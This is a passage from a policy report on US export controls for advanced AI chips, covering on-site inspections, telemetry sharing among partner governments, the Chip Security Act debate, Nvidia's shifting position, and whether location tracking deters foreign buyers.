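The hard part is deciding who can dismiss the auditor. If either government could do so immediately, the auditor might lose its job for finding something embarrassing. The agreement could require both governments to approve a dismissal, or keep the old auditor in place until they appoint a new one. In urgent cases, the agreement should let the auditor report a missing chip to both governments at the same time.

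### BIS needs the host government's permission to inspect

BIS officials have no police powers abroad, so an end-use check needs the cooperation of the host government as well as the company. Some governments allow the visits with little formality. Under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry helps arrange checks there and its officials attend them.

When a company applies to become a validated end user, reviewers consider its country's export controls and whether the company has agreed to on-site reviews, as the *Code of Federal Regulations* requires. But the company cannot consent on its government's behalf. If the Saudi government refused inspectors entry to a data center used by a ministry, a license signed by the Saudi company Humain would not get them access.

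Under a policy that BIS announced in October 2022, a company can nevertheless go on the Unverified List if its government prevents a check for 60 days. The list covers companies whose good faith BIS cannot confirm, and they lose access to license exceptions. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the stricter Entity List.

The policy produced some quick cooperation. In December 2022, BIS removed more than two dozen Chinese parties from the Unverified List after completing checks with the Chinese government's help. It also moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because Russia continued to prevent checks. This kind of pressure can get inspectors into a building, but it does not make it lawful to disclose a customer's records.

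Joint inspections would work for chips if the US side could choose the site, as the PCAOB did, and tell the host only shortly before the visit, since more notice would give a smuggler time to bring in dummy servers. BIS officials could check serial numbers while a local official or the joint auditor opened the customer files. The PCAOB's nine weeks in Hong Kong suggest that a full inspection would be slow, so governments would probably reserve it for large sites and cases with suspicious results.

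### What the current partnerships contain

As of early December 2026, none of the main US partnerships has published terms for sharing chip telemetry.

Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, started in December 2025. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the EU joined in June 2026. On November 15, ten countries, including India and the UAE, signed another declaration in San Francisco. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and infrastructure, and proposed five working groups, including one on "SI security and resilience". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI under an executive order that the Bureau of Industry and Security cites in its November rule.

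A working group on security could negotiate joint inspections or a list of telemetry fields to share, but the declaration does not appear to commit it to either. Importing countries could also cite the declaration to argue against sharing data. Its signatories say that unauthorized exposure of data from critical digital systems could cause significant harm, and a government could apply that to detailed readings from its data centers.

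Pax Silica's most concrete data project concerns cargo. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) describes Pax Pass, a platform for moving high-value goods in the AI supply chain. A related project, the Silicon Highway, would begin in Panama and combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records to find suspicious shipments. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) contains no confirmation that anyone had won the funding by mid-November, and it raises unanswered questions about access to the data. The system might catch a chip on its way to a forbidden buyer, but it is not designed to monitor chips after they reach a data center.

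G42 plans to fill that gap with an assurance framework, which it presents as a "replicable blueprint" for Pax Silica countries. No Pax Silica partner has announced that it will require the framework.

The American AI Exports Program, now called the American SI Exports Program, promotes packages of US technology that run from chips to applications. The Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia in November (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). These consortia get faster export control reviews and help from US diplomats. A second phase, which opened to applications on November 30, lets companies apply for single deals without offering a full package.

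The program does consider how exporters will control their products. Pillsbury lists end use, end users and cybersecurity among the selection factors, and Mondaq's *US Executive Order Propels American AI Exports* notes that consortia must comply with all relevant export controls. But these requirements apply to sellers and do not give a cloud company in Mumbai or Riyadh permission under local law to send the records a seller might need. Faster review also does not mean that license conditions will be lighter.

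The bilateral partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the UAE might contain such terms, but too little detail about either is public to tell. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a CSET report written before the G42 and Humain approvals, predicted that US licenses in both countries would require logging, auditability and US inspection rights. The Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement has a joint compliance committee that is supposed to meet quarterly, and provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London. However, it appears to cover only the systems Microsoft operates inside G42's data centers.

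Chavez warns that revoking a license is costly and comes only after the damage is done. He proposes turning the validated end user program into jointly managed arrangements with close allies, who would help set security standards and share enforcement. Such an arrangement would be a good place to specify a local recipient and a closed list of fields, and the two governments could begin with a pilot at one data center. Chavez expects the negotiations to be diplomatically and technically complex. India and the UAE could raise the idea in the new Pax Silica working group, while the EU and Saudi Arabia, which did not sign the November declaration, might need separate talks.

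## Whether telemetry demands drive buyers away from US chips

Sharing agreements are useful only if other countries still want American chips. US technology trade groups have told Congress that mandatory tracking would drive customers away even if nobody read their data.

### The industry's argument

The groups object mainly to the Chip Security Act, the pending bill on location verification. TechNet, which lobbies for American technology companies, argues that foreign governments could see remote verification as giving Washington "ongoing technical visibility" into systems on their territory. Those governments might then require companies to keep data in the country, restrict US technology or demand locally controlled alternatives. TechNet thinks the perception alone could cause this, so proof that the checks exposed no user data might not prevent it.

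The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) expects Chinese companies to benefit. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, ITI's Mike Flynn predicts that they would advertise their products as "tracking-free". Flynn notes that some countries are seeking open-source replacements for US software and that others have banned certain US software in government. He also objects that the version of the bill then going to committee mentioned "workload verification methods", which could lead to reports on customers' computing jobs.

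The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has focused on feasibility. In March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026).

### The reply

Supporters of the bill answer that a location check would collect less data than the industry already does. *The Chip Security Act*, published by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, points out that operators already record each chip's power use, which can reveal when a customer is training a model. A location check would show only that a chip is within about 50 miles of a place.

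The Action Fund also argues that tracking would help exports. Without it, the US must either restrict sales to countries where smuggling is likely, which pushes those countries toward Chinese suppliers, or sell freely and tolerate the smuggling. If officials could check where chips were, they could approve more sales.

The supporters are right about what pings collect, but that doesn't fully answer the concern about how buyers perceive the requirement, because buyers may also be considering what later laws could require. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, plans to propose a law in 2027 under which advanced GPUs would need a valid license before they could connect. The current bill does not require kill switches, but a ministry that expects to use its chips for five years could reasonably worry about Foster's plan. Workload verification would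 also collect far more than the ping the Action Fund gives as an example.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The trade groups' members sell the chips and would have to carry out the checks. The Action Fund campaigns for the bill and accuses companies of profiting from every chip sold, wherever it ends up. Flynn's article appeared in an Indian trade magazine, but he represents American sellers. He calls allies' worries about US technology "unfounded". Still, sellers talk to foreign customers every day, so their prediction is worth testing.

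### What Nvidia has said about tracking

Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that the company could meet the bill's location requirements. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026), he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

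The account is plausible. Foster had argued in 2025 that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Nvidia acknowledged that year that it could develop a system to send limited telemetry, including location, as AI Frontiers reported in May. The private remark therefore went only a little further than Nvidia's public position, but it contradicted the doubts its trade association later expressed.

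In public, Nvidia mostly resisted compulsory tracking. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. That August, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejected built-in controls but accepted "optional software features, controlled by the user". In October 2026, when MIT Technology Review asked whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling, Nvidia avoided the question and called diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own computing power.

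On November 30, Nvidia made the software compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, explicitly to combat smuggling. It also endorsed legislation to give BIS's remote access rule a firmer legal basis. Bloomberg described the program as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). On December 3, Huang told senators that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

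Nvidia's earlier worries about customers may still have been sincere despite this reversal. Huang was about to face Congress over chip smuggling and his relationship with a woman whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia may have decided that angering Congress was a bigger risk than annoying neoclouds, which have few other sources of comparable chips.

### China and the H20

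China's reaction to the H20 is the closest thing to a test of TechNet's argument. No US rule required a tracker in the chip. But when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025, it cited both American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and the experts' claims, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Supporters of tracking had also argued that their proposal was practical because the technology was ready.

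Days later, a senior US official confirmed that Washington was exploring better location tracking for chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). The episode supports TechNet's claim that a proposal alone can make a government suspicious. The effect of that suspicion on sales is much harder to determine.

Nvidia reported no H20 sales to China in the quarter that ended on July 27, 2025. The summons came four days after the quarter closed, so it cannot have caused the lack of sales. US restrictions had blocked sales for most of the period. In August, the Trump administration announced that it would allow some sales in return for 15% of the revenue, but Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not yet published a regulation codifying the arrangement, according to Fortune (2025).

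Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. The chip brought in only $50 million, according to TrendForce, or 1% to 2.5% of the estimate. Nvidia had export licenses by then, so the shortage of Chinese orders mattered more than licensing. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, blamed geopolitical tensions and growing competition.

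Several other causes could explain the missing orders:

- **Industrial policy.** Beijing was urging Chinese businesses to buy from local chip suppliers, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*.
- **Earlier security warnings.** On July 21, ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned about backdoors in foreign chips and suggested domestic ones for sensitive posts.
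- **American remarks.** President Trump called the H20 "obsolete". Geopolitechs reports that Chinese skepticism also grew after two US cabinet members described the chip as not advanced and suggested that selling it could hold back Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor.

In 2023, before Congress considered the Chip Security Act, Chinese regulators failed the American memory chip maker Micron in a cybersecurity review, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. China was therefore willing to reject US suppliers without a tracking proposal, though the proposal gave it a convenient reason to do so.

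Sales of the more powerful H200 have also been small. The first shipments to China under a new US license made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue that quarter, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). Nvidia forecast no data center computing revenue from China for the following quarter. Applicants for H200 licenses have to name some remote users, but the sales figures don't show how much this condition, rather than Beijing's preference for local chips, reduced sales.

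Chinese demand for smuggled chips suggests that many buyers care more about performance than about hidden trackers. In May 2025, AI Frontiers cited a forthcoming CNAS estimate that smugglers had moved about 100,000 export-controlled GPUs into China in 2024, with a plausible range from tens of thousands to a million.

### Buyers in other countries

Saudi Arabia and the UAE are better evidence of what friendly governments will accept. Companies in both countries agreed to reporting requirements to get Nvidia chips, and G42 offered more monitoring than any published rule required. But Transformer noted in 2025 that Chinese competitors were still far behind in quality and scale, so these agreements are weak evidence of what buyers would do if they had a good alternative.

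European governments want to depend less on American cloud companies, but mostly for reasons other than chip telemetry. CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives*, a Reuters article, links the trend to US trade policy, American support for far-right parties, and concern about privacy and surveillance. Europe's proposed rules for public cloud purchases cover the whole service, and a European operator might be able to meet them with Nvidia chips, so a purchase from a "sovereign" cloud is not necessarily a lost sale for Nvidia.

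The public money is also small compared with Nvidia's sales. The Next Web calculates that Europe's committed public funding for seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large data centers, equals about one day of Nvidia's data center sales. Those sales are $89 billion a quarter, or roughly $1 billion a day. Private investors may add much more, and European buyers could still decide to avoid US chips later, but the current spending is not evidence that they are leaving.

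Nvidia's November requirement is too new to have affected sales. None of the four importing governments appears to have objected publicly in the first few days. In one early commercial reaction, Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, the American supplier that would adopt Fleet Intelligence to help its Malaysian customers get approved, complained more about the new US rules than about the software. He told Martin that the rules imposed "an entirely new layer of compliance" on honest customers and risked "vilifying an entire region".

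Malaysia, one of the five countries where BIS now requires a license for advanced chips, shows how a government under US pressure might respond. On November 12, before the license requirement and Nvidia's announcement, its trade minister said the government was considering its own law to monitor data centers and their use of chips. The law would require developers to disclose who operates each site, where it is and how many GPUs they are importing, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Later that month, the government was preparing to advise data center operators about companies on US blacklists, according to Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

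Malaysian investors seem much more worried about losing chips and customers than about telemetry. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cites banking executives who said that lenders had held up about half of all financing deals for planned data centers by November 13. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes the risk to projects that depend on Chinese companies' demand for AI computing. For developers of such projects, a daily location check might be a small burden in exchange for a reliable supply of chips.

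None of these cases shows a buyer giving up US chips because of location checks alone, but they don't rule out TechNet's prediction over a longer period. A government that resents foreign monitoring might spend years funding alternatives before it can switch, and it would be freer to switch once Chinese or domestic chips improved.

### The State Department cable

The US is also lobbying other countries to relax the kinds of laws that could obstruct its requests for chip records. In a cable dated February 18, 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to oppose "unnecessarily burdensome regulations, such as data localization mandates". He cited the GDPR as an example of excessive restrictions on processing data and sending it abroad.

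According to the Reuters article carried by CP24, Rubio argued that data sovereignty laws raise costs and cybersecurity risks, limit AI and cloud services, and expand government control in ways that can harm civil liberties. The cable asked diplomats to track new proposals and promote the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum. The US, Mexico, Canada, Australia, Japan and others set up the forum in 2022 to support data flows and privacy.

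The cable and the chip rules serve the same American interests, since looser transfer rules would help US cloud companies do business abroad and make it easier for BIS to obtain records. The two policies are harder to reconcile in principle. Rubio accused China of combining attractive infrastructure projects with data policies that give it access to information for surveillance. An Indian or European official could make a similar complaint about a country that supplies chips on the condition that it learns who uses them.

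Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud expert and former member of the board that regulates the country's intelligence services, told Reuters that Washington was demanding that Europeans disregard privacy rules that could hinder American business. He was talking about how technology companies handle data, not about chip telemetry. But regular American requests for customers' names would probably make his criticism more persuasive in Europe.

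The US can consistently support the free movement of commercial data while asking for limited information about its most sensitive exports. The best defense of this position is that a condition on one dangerous product is different from a restriction on ordinary data. Governments often check what happens to sensitive exports after delivery, and the EU has its own controls on dual-use goods. A localization law, by contrast, can cover huge amounts of everyday business data that pose no comparable risk.

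To be consistent, the US would have to accept similar conditions from other countries. The Dutch company ASML makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines. If the Netherlands asked American factories for regular proof of where those machines were, the US would have little basis to refuse.

This defense works well for a signed location reply, which describes only the exported chip. It is weaker for owners' names and job logs, because those records describe people and companies that may have had no part in the purchase. The GDPR rules that Rubio criticized exist partly to protect those people.

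The defense also holds only if buyers can refuse the terms and buy elsewhere, which is difficult while Nvidia dominates the market. American diplomats could make a better case in Brussels or New Delhi if BIS published a short list of the records it needs and agreed to answer equivalent requests from other exporting countries.
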